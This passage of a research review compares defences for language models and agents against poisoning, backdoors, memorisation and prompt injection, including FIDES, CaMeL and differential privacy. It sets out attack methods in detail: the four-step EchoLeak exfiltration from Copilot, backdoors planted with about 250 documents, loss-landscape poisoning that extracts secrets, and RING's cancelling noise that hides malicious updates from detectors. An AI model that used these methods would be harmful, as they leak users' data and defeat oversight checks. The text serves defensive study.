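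Differential privacy is the clearest example of one defence helping against two kinds of attack on a language model. Waheed and colleagues tested it against a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When the attacker had planted 67 film reviews, even the looser privacy budget of ε = 8 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With 3,367 poisoned reviews, however, the backdoor still worked 97.3% of the time. They did not test membership inference on this model, so the evidence that it protects privacy is the formal guarantee, which is loose at ε = 8.

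Developers may also be able to reduce a defence's harmful side effects without giving it up. Meng and colleagues looked for neurons that affected two risks in opposite directions, and kept their weights fixed while training the defence. In five cases where a defence had increased another risk, freezing these weights cancelled between 35% and 196% of the increase, so in the best case the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. The defence still met its original target each time. The researchers chose these cases because they already knew about the side effect, and a developer would also have to measure the other risks before knowing what to repair.

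## The view that separate defences should be combined around the model

Some researchers prefer a separate defence for each route of attack, with as many as possible placed around the model instead of inside it. One reason is that two defences that retrain a model can interfere with each other because both change the same weights, while a check that runs outside the model does not change them.

Attacks also reach a model at different times. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, match defences to the stages of a model's development and use. Developers can clean data and record its origin while collecting it, train the model for robustness, and filter inputs and outputs once the model is in use. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, classify defences in a similar way from 198 papers and include the software around the model. The energy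 supplier would screen its old emails before fine-tuning, limit memorisation during fine-tuning, and afterwards control what the chatbot can do with new messages.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) explains why the controls around a model matter. The paper considers a destructive rule that lies dormant in many AI agents (models that can use tools such as email or a file system) until a later message activates it. The rule could enter through the model's weights before release, through an agent's stored memory or add-on software afterwards, or by spreading from agent to agent. Scanning the weights would close only one of these routes. But the rule can do damage only if the agent has permission to delete files or send data, and a backdoored model on an isolated computer cannot send anything out. Permissions matter for clean models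 too, because one with too many can cause serious harm after a single prompt injection.

Matsuoka therefore recommends checking permissions outside the model, protecting backups from the agents, recording where stored memory came from, and isolating agents from each other. The analysis joins attacks that researchers have demonstrated separately. Matsuoka found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole chain.

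### Predicting which defences conflict

A developer who combines defences needs to know whether one will undo another. Testing every pair is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose Def\Con, a way to predict conflicts without training any models. An older rule of thumb approves two defences if they act at different stages (before, during or after training) and rejects them if they act at the same stage. Def\Con replaces this with two tests, where the second defence is the one applied later:

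- If both act at the same stage, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or all the training data, because it then overwrites the first.
- If they act at different stages, they conflict only when the first relies on an attack technique, such as a backdoor, and the second protects against that technique, whether deliberately or as a side effect.

Watermarks, which help an owner recognise a stolen model, illustrate each outcome. One kind alters a small share of the finished model's answers, so that a copy trained on those answers picks up a recognisable pattern. Def\Con predicts that adding this watermark after training with DP-SGD is compatible, because the two defences act at different stages and DP-SGD does not rely on an attack technique. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, the copy reproduced the watermark 100% of the time with or without DP-SGD, and the privacy budget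 stayed at 1.36.

Another kind of watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants in the training data. The developer may later fine-tune the model on clean data to remove any backdoors planted by an attacker. The two defences again act at different stages, but this time the fine-tuning removes backdoors and the watermark is one, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Fine-tuning cut the watermark's success rate from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as random guessing among ten types of clothing. Changing the trigger size or adding more watermarked pictures did not solve the problem.

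Duddu and colleagues scored Def\Con by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. On eight pairs from earlier studies, Def\Con scored 90% and the older rule 40%. The researchers had used earlier studies to design Def\Con, so their 30 new pairs are a fairer test. On these, Def\Con scored 81% and the older rule 36%. Def\Con's score rose to 86% after they found settings that made one conflicting pair compatible.

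Def\Con's errors on the new pairs were all missed conflicts. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because a developer would wrongly believe that both defences still worked. One missed conflict involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a model to weaken backdoors. Pruning reduced accuracy under evasion attacks from 76.6% to 46.0% on the clothing pictures, and from 37.4% to zero on photographs of faces. The researchers suspect that the model used some of the same weights for the backdoor and for resisting evasion.

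These experiments used small image classifiers, and the researchers left out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training. One of those pairs was adversarial training with DP-SGD, for which Def\Con predicts a conflict. Def\Con can help the energy supplier spot an obvious mistake, but the supplier would still need to test the combined defences on its own chatbot.

### Removing duplicate text

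Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text from training data, might help against both memorisation and poisoning. It also needs few resources. Chen and colleagues list it as a routine step in preparing data, alongside filtering for quality.

The privacy argument for deduplication is that models memorise repeated text more readily. Rashid and colleagues found that repeating records in the fine-tuning data greatly increased extraction. This supports deduplication only indirectly, because they added copies rather than removing them from a real dataset.

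Deduplication can also make differential privacy, whose guarantee weakens when quoted replies repeat a private detail, more useful. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, five records that mention one customer's illness can together multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 1.65. If the company deletes the quoted copies, the limit falls to about 1.1.

The same calculation applies to an attacker who sends one poisoned email many times. However, an attacker can easily vary the copies, which is why deduplication did not stop the attack by Panda and colleagues. Their result concerns leakage, so we can only infer how much deduplication would weaken a backdoor. It should catch an attacker careless enough to plant thousands of identical examples, but a backdoor needs only the trigger and the intended response to recur, so the attacker can vary the rest of the text.

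Deduplication may also remove useful repetition. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models learned a fact only after seeing it several times. If the supplier's staff always explained an unusual tariff in the same words, deleting the repeats could stop a privately trained chatbot from learning the explanation.

### Labelling data by trust and secrecy

Cleaning the training data does not protect against a hostile email that arrives after training. Information-flow control deals with such emails by labelling data and using ordinary program code to check the labels before an agent acts, so the wording of an email cannot make the code ignore a label.

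*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this approach. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another listing who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is trusted only if all the sources are, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

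FIDES then applies two main rules, alone or together depending on the tool:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

Suppose a stranger emails the energy supplier with a hidden instruction to forward Anna's account details. Only Anna and the staff may read her account, so the second rule blocks the chatbot from sending the details to the stranger, even if it tries to follow the instruction. Because the email is untrusted, the first rule would also stop it from making the chatbot close her account.

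Applied simply, these rules would make an agent almost useless, because once it had read one untrusted email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. If an employee asks the agent to send a manager a summary of three emails, the main model receives only placeholders for the emails. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The main model then sends the summary to the manager without reading it, so the choice of action and recipient depends only on the employee's request.

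Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: one model plans from the user's request, another processes untrusted data without tools, and an interpreter tracks where data came from and checks security rules before each tool call. The first model writes the plan as a computer program before any data arrives, so data can determine which branch runs but cannot add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its main model may choose to read hidden text, although its later decisions count as untrusted.

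### How many tasks the agents can still complete

Researchers test both systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments. Some of the data the agent reads contains injected instructions. In tests by Costa and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent. When a model first removed the tools a task did not need, 20 succeeded. With its rules switched off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, and none did with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

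The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that a company would choose the right labels.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
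| Labels and rules, without hidden text | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% without a defence to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss is unavoidable because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the placeholders, and using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

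Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite the original CaMeL and FIDES papers for reductions in task completion of up to 30%.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because many agents without such rules ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the main model about the labels and rules so that it can plan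 around them.

Prudentia also lets the agent ask a person to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each task. This saves time, but if the person wrongly approves a hostile email, the agent can carry out all ten tasks. The security results depend on the assumption that people make no such mistakes.

On WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks, attackers diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. These tasks were unusually favourable because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and never needed to read the untrusted text.

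### When labels disappear between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately may not be enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to search a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

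The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as untrusted. The coordinator then included it, without the untrusted label, in a written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. An interpreter blocks any request that puts data from a tool into the instruction channel. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

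Results varied widely between the models included in the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger attacks, since other researchers have used attacks adapted to each model to break every leading model they tested. The experiments also ran with CaMeL's rules about who may receive what switched off, so they tested only the separation between plans and data.

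Stronger models lose less from these restrictions. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 for the strongest two.

### EchoLeak and the missing check on replies

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, shows where labels would have to take effect. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could have stolen confidential data by sending a single email. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

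The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions that looked like a normal request to an employee, which got it past Microsoft's detector for prompt injections.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and added an image link to its reply, with the confidential data in the link's address. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise the format.
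4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically. It should have blocked unknown websites, but the link went through an approved Microsoft service, which passed the data to the attacker.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked data in a similar way to EchoLeak, except that the user had to click a link.

Labels could have stopped the last step. The attacker was not authorised to read the confidential data, so a rule about recipients would have blocked the request for the image. But FIDES would not have done this by default, because it checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. Costa and colleagues note that developers can check replies too. To stop an attack like EchoLeak, developers would have to treat every image or link in a reply as a message to whoever runs the website it points to.

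Hiding the email from the main model would not have been enough, because the second model could still have followed the email's instructions while writing a summary. If the second model also had the confidential files, it could have put their contents in a link.

EchoLeak also weakens a common argument for combining defences. If three filters each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But Aim Security's researchers studied Copilot's three protections and found a way around each one. Against an attacker who does this, adding more filters that look for suspicious patterns helps much less than that calculation suggests. A rule about recipients is stronger because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

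### What the labels leave unprotected

A wrong label can defeat the whole system. The energy supplier might label its customer database as trusted because staff maintain it, even though customers can write notes in it for the meter reader. An instruction hidden in one of these notes would then count as trusted. Labelling the whole database as untrusted would be safer but would block more of the chatbot's ordinary work.

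Some attacks are possible even when all the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues note that an injected email could make the second model write an empty summary. It could also make the model include a fraudulent payment link. Requiring every message to contain only trusted text would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending summaries of ordinary emails. FIDES also controls only the direct copying of data. If the chatbot refers customers to a debt adviser only when they are in arrears, the referral reveals the debt.

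FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all trust the user, so they don't defend against jailbreaks. But the energy supplier's user may be a stranger on the website. A rule about recipients could still stop the chatbot from showing that person someone else's account, if the company applied the rule to replies. Preventing harmful answers in general would require a separate jailbreak defence, which may refuse legitimate requests, slow the chatbot down or add a filter that attackers can exploit for denial of service.

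The systems also assume that the model is trustworthy, so they cannot remove a backdoor from its weights. Hiding emails from the main model would keep it from seeing any trigger they contain. But Matsuoka points out that a trigger can also be a date or the name of a tool, which the main model may see in trusted data. A harmful action would then look like a trusted decision, and only the limits on the chatbot's permissions would contain the damage.

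Memorised secrets are even harder to control, because FIDES labels a model's output according to the data in its prompt, not its training data. If a harmless question led the chatbot to recite Anna's old email from its weights, the reply would have the same label as the question, and the rules could allow it to go to anyone. The company could restrict every reply to people allowed to read all the training emails, but no customer would qualify, so the chatbot could not answer customers. To protect Anna's email, the company would have to leave it out of the fine-tuning data or limit its influence during training.

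## Whether differential privacy stops realistic poisoning in a usable model

Differential privacy limits the effect of poisoning, but the limit weakens with every record the attacker adds. Its practical value therefore depends on how many records a real attack needs, and on how useful the model remains under a privacy budget strict enough to protect against that many.

### A few hundred documents are enough

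Earlier work on poisoning during pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be the hardest to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

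The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, as in the denial-of-service attack by Zhang and colleagues. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each combination of settings, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

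The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and adding clean data hardly changed the attack's success rate. The energy supplier would therefore gain little protection from having twice as many clean emails.

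The figure of 250 will not hold for every attack. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pre-training did not work. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But one person could easily publish a few hundred documents, so a defence against poisoning should at least cope with that many.

### The budget that the bound would require

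Under pure differential privacy, k poisoned records can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε). If the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance after clean training, the bound stops giving any limit when:

ε = ln(1,000,000) / 250 ≈ 0.055

Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1% would take a privacy budget of about 0.037. Waheed et al. and Ramesh et al. trained their private language models with budgets between 1 and 16.

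The finding by Souly and colleagues favours differential privacy in one respect. The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data, so the target of 0.055 stays the same however large the dataset grows. If attackers had needed a fixed share, the budget would have had to shrink as datasets grew. A given budget also becomes easier to meet with more data, because the developer can use larger batches, in which the same amount of noise has less effect.

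### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released openly. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a budget of ε = 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion. With that budget and the same one-in-a-million starting point, the bound covers six poisoned records.

A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Before training, the developers packed short documents together and split long ones. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would occupy parts of at least two sequences. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Both choices make the bound harder to satisfy:

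| What counts as a record | Records in 250 poisoned documents | ε above which the bound gives no limit |
|---|---|---|
| A whole document, used once | 250 | 0.055 |
| A sequence, with two for each document | 500 | 0.028 |
| A sequence, with each document sampled seven times | 3,500 | 0.004 |

If each document spans two sequences, VaultGemma's guarantee covers three poisoned documents, or fewer if the sampling repeats them. The tighter calculations for groups of records might raise that number.

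A rough calculation from the published settings shows why noise that hides one record may not hide 250 poisoned documents. Training used each sequence about four times, and clipping limited the effect of each use to a length C, so one sequence can push the weights by about 4C. The noise added over 100,000 steps typically amounts to about 194C in any one direction, which easily hides a single sequence. But 500 poisoned sequences that all pushed the same way could reach about 2,000C, ten times the noise. This is the attacker's best case, because real poisoned gradients do not all point the same way, and they shrink once the model has learned the backdoor.

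### What VaultGemma gives up

The guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
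| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer training recipe. The large loss on trivia fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that private training makes rare facts hard to learn.

In return, the developers found no memorised text. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never continued one with the next 50 tokens, even allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had reproduced some training text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, call VaultGemma's result surprising and argue that the test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorise.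 Text that occurs in many sequences is an obvious candidate for memorisation, because the privacy guarantee weakens with each copy.

The developers reported no poisoning tests. The closest evidence is the Llama classifier that Waheed and colleagues trained with ε = 8. It resisted a backdoor planted with 67 film reviews but not one planted with 3,367. An attack with 250 documents falls between those two numbers.

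### Isolating a secret by raising the error around it

Poisoning can also target privacy. Differential privacy's guarantee for a single record should hold however much poison the attacker adds, but Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that their attack of this kind can bypass differential privacy.

The attacker knows the words that come before a secret, such as a named person's social security number, and wants to learn the secret. In an ordinary model, the loss is usually only a little lower for the true number than for other numbers in the same place. The attack raises the loss for many wrong numbers, while the victim's own training lowers it for the right one. The model can fit both only by memorising the true number as an exception. This attack makes many wrong numbers less likely, whereas *Truth Serum* trained the model to assign high probability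 to one wrong continuation.

The researchers found that success depends on a ratio:

loss ratio = loss on the secret / average loss on similar wrong numbers

In successful attacks, the ratio was mostly between 0.01 and 0.06. About 100 planted examples per secret worked best when the attacker could only supply data, and 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack.

They tested three attackers. The most powerful can change what the training program minimises. The second can only contribute text, and uses a stand-in model of the same design as the victim's to create examples that have a similar effect during ordinary training. The third is one of ten participants in federated learning, where each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and a server averages the results. The table shows how many of 100 secrets the finished model gave a probability above 50%. At that probability, two attempts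 are enough to produce the secret at least three times out of four.

| Attacker | Six models with 82 to 355 million parameters | Three Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0–1% | 0% |
| Controls the training objective | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Supplies text only | 54–76% | 98–100% |
| One of ten federated participants | 85–100% | 83–97% |

Without poisoning, federated training exposed at most 7% of the secrets by the same measure. The paper's introduction gives 86% as the highest rate for the attacker who only supplies text, but its results for the Llama models are higher. The attack also worked on three models that read images of medical forms, where poisoned data alone exposed 83% to 90% of the secrets. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, so an ordinary quality check would probably not have revealed the poisoning.

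These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical company. In the main experiments, the researchers trained for 20 passes over the data, so the model saw each secret 20 times. Their attacker also had to know the context of each secret and plant about 100 matching examples. Someone attacking the energy supplier would need to know how a particular customer's account number appears in the emails. The attack by Panda and colleagues required much less knowledge.

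### The test against differential privacy

Al Mamun and colleagues then repeated the attack on GPT-2 Small while training it with DP-SGD. They used the most powerful attacker and tracked one secret, a nine-digit number. Direct generation failed at every noise level, meaning the model's most probable answer was never the secret.

They next tried a probing attack, which does not need the model to write the secret at all. The attacker asks for the loss on a candidate number and on slightly altered versions of it, and calculates:

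sensitivity = (average loss on altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

A high value means that the candidate sits at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss, as a memorised number would. The attacker ranks all the candidates by this score. Without poisoning, the secret never reached the top 100. With poisoning, the results depended on the noise:

| Noise multiplier | Reported ε | Loss on validation text | Position of the secret |
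|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that the probing attack recovers secrets at privacy budgets that keep a model usable. The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, which provides no privacy guarantee. The models trained with a finite ε were all poor. At ε = 10, the poisoned model had a loss of 4.81 (a perplexity of about 123), compared with 0.68 (about 2) for an unpoisoned model trained with almost no noise. Private training caused most of this damage, since the unpoisoned model at ε = 10 had a loss of 4.77.

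Ranking in the top 100 at ε = 10 is also weak evidence of a leak. The secret's score was 0.67 standard deviations below the average for the wrong numbers. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates would have ranked above the secret, so it could reach the top 100 only if the researchers ranked about 130 candidates or fewer. The paper does not state how many they ranked, but there are a billion nine-digit numbers.

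The length of the list determines how often the privacy guarantee would allow an attack to succeed. Suppose the secret is a random nine-digit number. If the model has never trained on it, an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. With ε = 10, training on the secret can multiply that chance by at most about 22,000, to about one in 45,000, plus δ. The chance of ranking the secret in the top 100 of all billion numbers would be at most about 0.2%, so an attack that did this reliably would reveal a fault in the private training. In a shortlist of 130, however, the secret has a good chance of reaching the top 100 by luck, so the guarantee does not rule out success.

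Al Mamun and colleagues explain their result by arguing that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the weights but not the shape of the loss around that record. This is wrong at any finite ε, because the guarantee applies to every set of possible models, including the set whose loss has a narrow dip at Anna's account number. The attacker calculates the loss from the weights, so the limit on what the weights reveal also applies to anything the attacker learns by probing the loss.

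The experiment is evidence against calling a model private after adding only a little noise. With a noise multiplier of 0.0001, the model was almost as good as an unpoisoned one and never wrote out the secret, but the probing attack still ranked the true number first. A company that tested the model only by asking for secrets would have missed the leak. Noise that weak is very unlikely to have stopped the model from writing out the secret, so the clipping in DP-SGD probably did. Clipping without enough noise can leave a leak in place and make it harder to notice.

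The attack requires the model's loss on text the attacker chooses, and the energy supplier's chatbot does not return that loss. The attack could still threaten a company that publishes its model's weights or provides detailed probabilities.

A developer who tuned private training carefully might get a much better model at ε = 10, so the poor quality reported at that setting doesn't establish how much privacy has to reduce quality. DP-SGD works best with very large batches, and VaultGemma was trained with batches of about 518,000 sequences. Al Mamun and colleagues used batches of 64 in their other experiments with GPT-2.

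### How privacy noise hides a malicious update

In federated learning, differential privacy can weaken other defences against poisoning. Participants often clip their updates and add noise before sending them, so that the server cannot reconstruct their data. The server may also discard updates that seem malicious. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that do both.

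Many detectors rely on the fact that participants who plant the same backdoor send updates that point in similar directions and lie close together, unlike those of honest participants. Privacy noise destroys this pattern. An update has as many dimensions as the model has weights, and two random vectors in that many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Once the noise is larger than the updates, all of them look equally unrelated, whether they come from attackers or not.

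Adding the required noise helps disguise an attacker's update but also weakens the backdoor. Without the noise, the backdoor stays strong, but several detectors can recognise the update. The researchers' attack, RING, avoids this trade-off by having the malicious participants coordinate their noise so that it adds up to zero. In the simplest case, one participant adds a random vector and another subtracts it. Each update looks noisy when the server inspects it, but the noise cancels out in the average and the backdoor remains.

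RING succeeded in 90.3% of cases on average across four datasets and six detectors. Attackers who followed the privacy rules succeeded in 57.5% of cases, and those who skipped the noise succeeded in 51.9%. In the main tests, a fifth of the participants in each round were malicious. When there were only two attackers, they were sometimes easy to catch because their noise vectors are exact opposites. On handwritten digits, one detector limited two attackers to a 4% success rate, but four attackers reached 93% against it.

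Stricter privacy could even help RING. On the digits, three of the detectors reduced its success rate to between 11% and 14% at ε = 10, because there was too little noise to hide the attack. At the stricter setting of ε = 5, it succeeded almost every time against all three. Stricter privacy did hinder attackers who added the noise honestly. Without any detector, their success rate fell from 96.6% at ε = 5 to 77.3% at ε = 1.

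The server could add its own noise after averaging, and the attackers cannot cancel that noise. In a test on the digits, this cut RING's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing.

This is consistent with the poisoning bound, which assumes that the training program clips and adds noise to every record as specified. RING's participants run part of the training program themselves. A customer who emails the energy supplier has no such control, because the company would apply DP-SGD to everyone's emails. The models in the study were small classifiers of images and tweets, but the geometric problem could affect larger models too. When Al Mamun and colleagues tested detectors against their federated attack without privacy noise, one that compares the directions of updates caught the attacker and rejected no honest participants.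 If participants added noise, it might hide the differences in direction that this detector relies on.

### When the server plants the backdoor

A second federated study, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), used much larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a different attacker, a dishonest server. The server uses the participants' updates to work out roughly what their training texts are about, writes similar texts with an advertisement added, and fine-tunes the finished model on them just before release. The model then recommends a particular clinic when a medical question ends with a request for one, and otherwise answers normally.

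Zhu and colleagues tested whether noise added by the participants would prevent this. The largest noise multiplier at which training stayed stable was 0.0001. Even this reduced the clean model's average score on medical questions from 7.69 to 3.69 out of 10, as judged by another language model. The backdoor still worked every time with full fine-tuning and 95% of the time with LoRA. The researchers acknowledge that such light noise is not a practical form of differential privacy, so the test does not show what a meaningful privacy budget would do.

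A stricter privacy budget would probably not have stopped this attacker, because the server plants the backdoor after the private training has finished, when the limit on each record's influence no longer applies. The noise did make it harder for the server to reconstruct the participants' texts, which could make the poisoned model's answers less natural.

Further training by the participants worked better. In a test without privacy noise, the backdoor's success fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps of fine-tuning on a participant's own clean data, and to 8% after 100 steps. Backdoors in other studies have survived fine-tuning, so it may not be a reliable defence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their trigger lost its effect because it was an ordinary request rather than a string of rare words.

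### The experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by running the same poisoning attacks on matched private and ordinary models. Each pair would share the same design, training data and number of parameters, which VaultGemma and Gemma 3 did not. The experiment would cover several privacy budgets, perhaps from ε = 0.05 to ε = 8, and a version that clips gradients but adds no noise. In each version, researchers would plant between 100 and several thousand poisoned documents and record how many the attack needs to succeed. They would also measure how much Loss Landscape Poisoning improves extraction when the attacker must consider the full range of possible secrets rather than a shortlist.

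A private model might resist a backdoor only because it learns less of everything, as VaultGemma's trivia scores suggest. To control for this, the researchers should also poison an equally weak ordinary model, such as a smaller one or one that stopped training early. If it took 5,000 poisoned documents to backdoor the private model and 250 to backdoor the weak ordinary one, differential privacy would be a practical defence, even though the bound gives no guarantee at that scale. If both took about the same number, the company could get the same protection from the weak ordinary model.

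Pre-training many such pairs would take a lot of computing power, since VaultGemma alone used 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Fine-tuning would take less, so it would be an easier place to start. Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning also depends on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, which is when the energy supplier would apply differential privacy. A fine-tuning experiment could also treat all emails from one sender as a single record, then let the attacker open more accounts.

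## Whether trade-offs found in small classifiers hold for language models

Private training with a budget strict enough to stop poisoning could make the energy supplier's chatbot easier to fool. The evidence for this side effect comes from small image classifiers, as does the evidence for the reverse one, that adversarial training makes a model leak more about its training data.

### Fooling private models that read digits

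Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with and without DP-SGD. One was a version of LeNet, and the other was a custom network from an earlier study, which had reported that some private models resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. The researchers kept the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) fixed and varied the clipping limit C and the noise multiplier σ.

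They used three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient in small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's answers. It starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong.

The table shows how often the Boundary Attack succeeded with a total change of at most 1, and how large a change the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to succeed every time. If a model is robust, the Boundary Attack rarely succeeds within that limit and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a large change.

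| Training | Boundary Attack, LeNet | Boundary Attack, custom | Change needed, LeNet | Change needed, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 41.2% | 17.0% | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 1 | 36.3% | 22.6% | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% | 0.63 | 0.29 |

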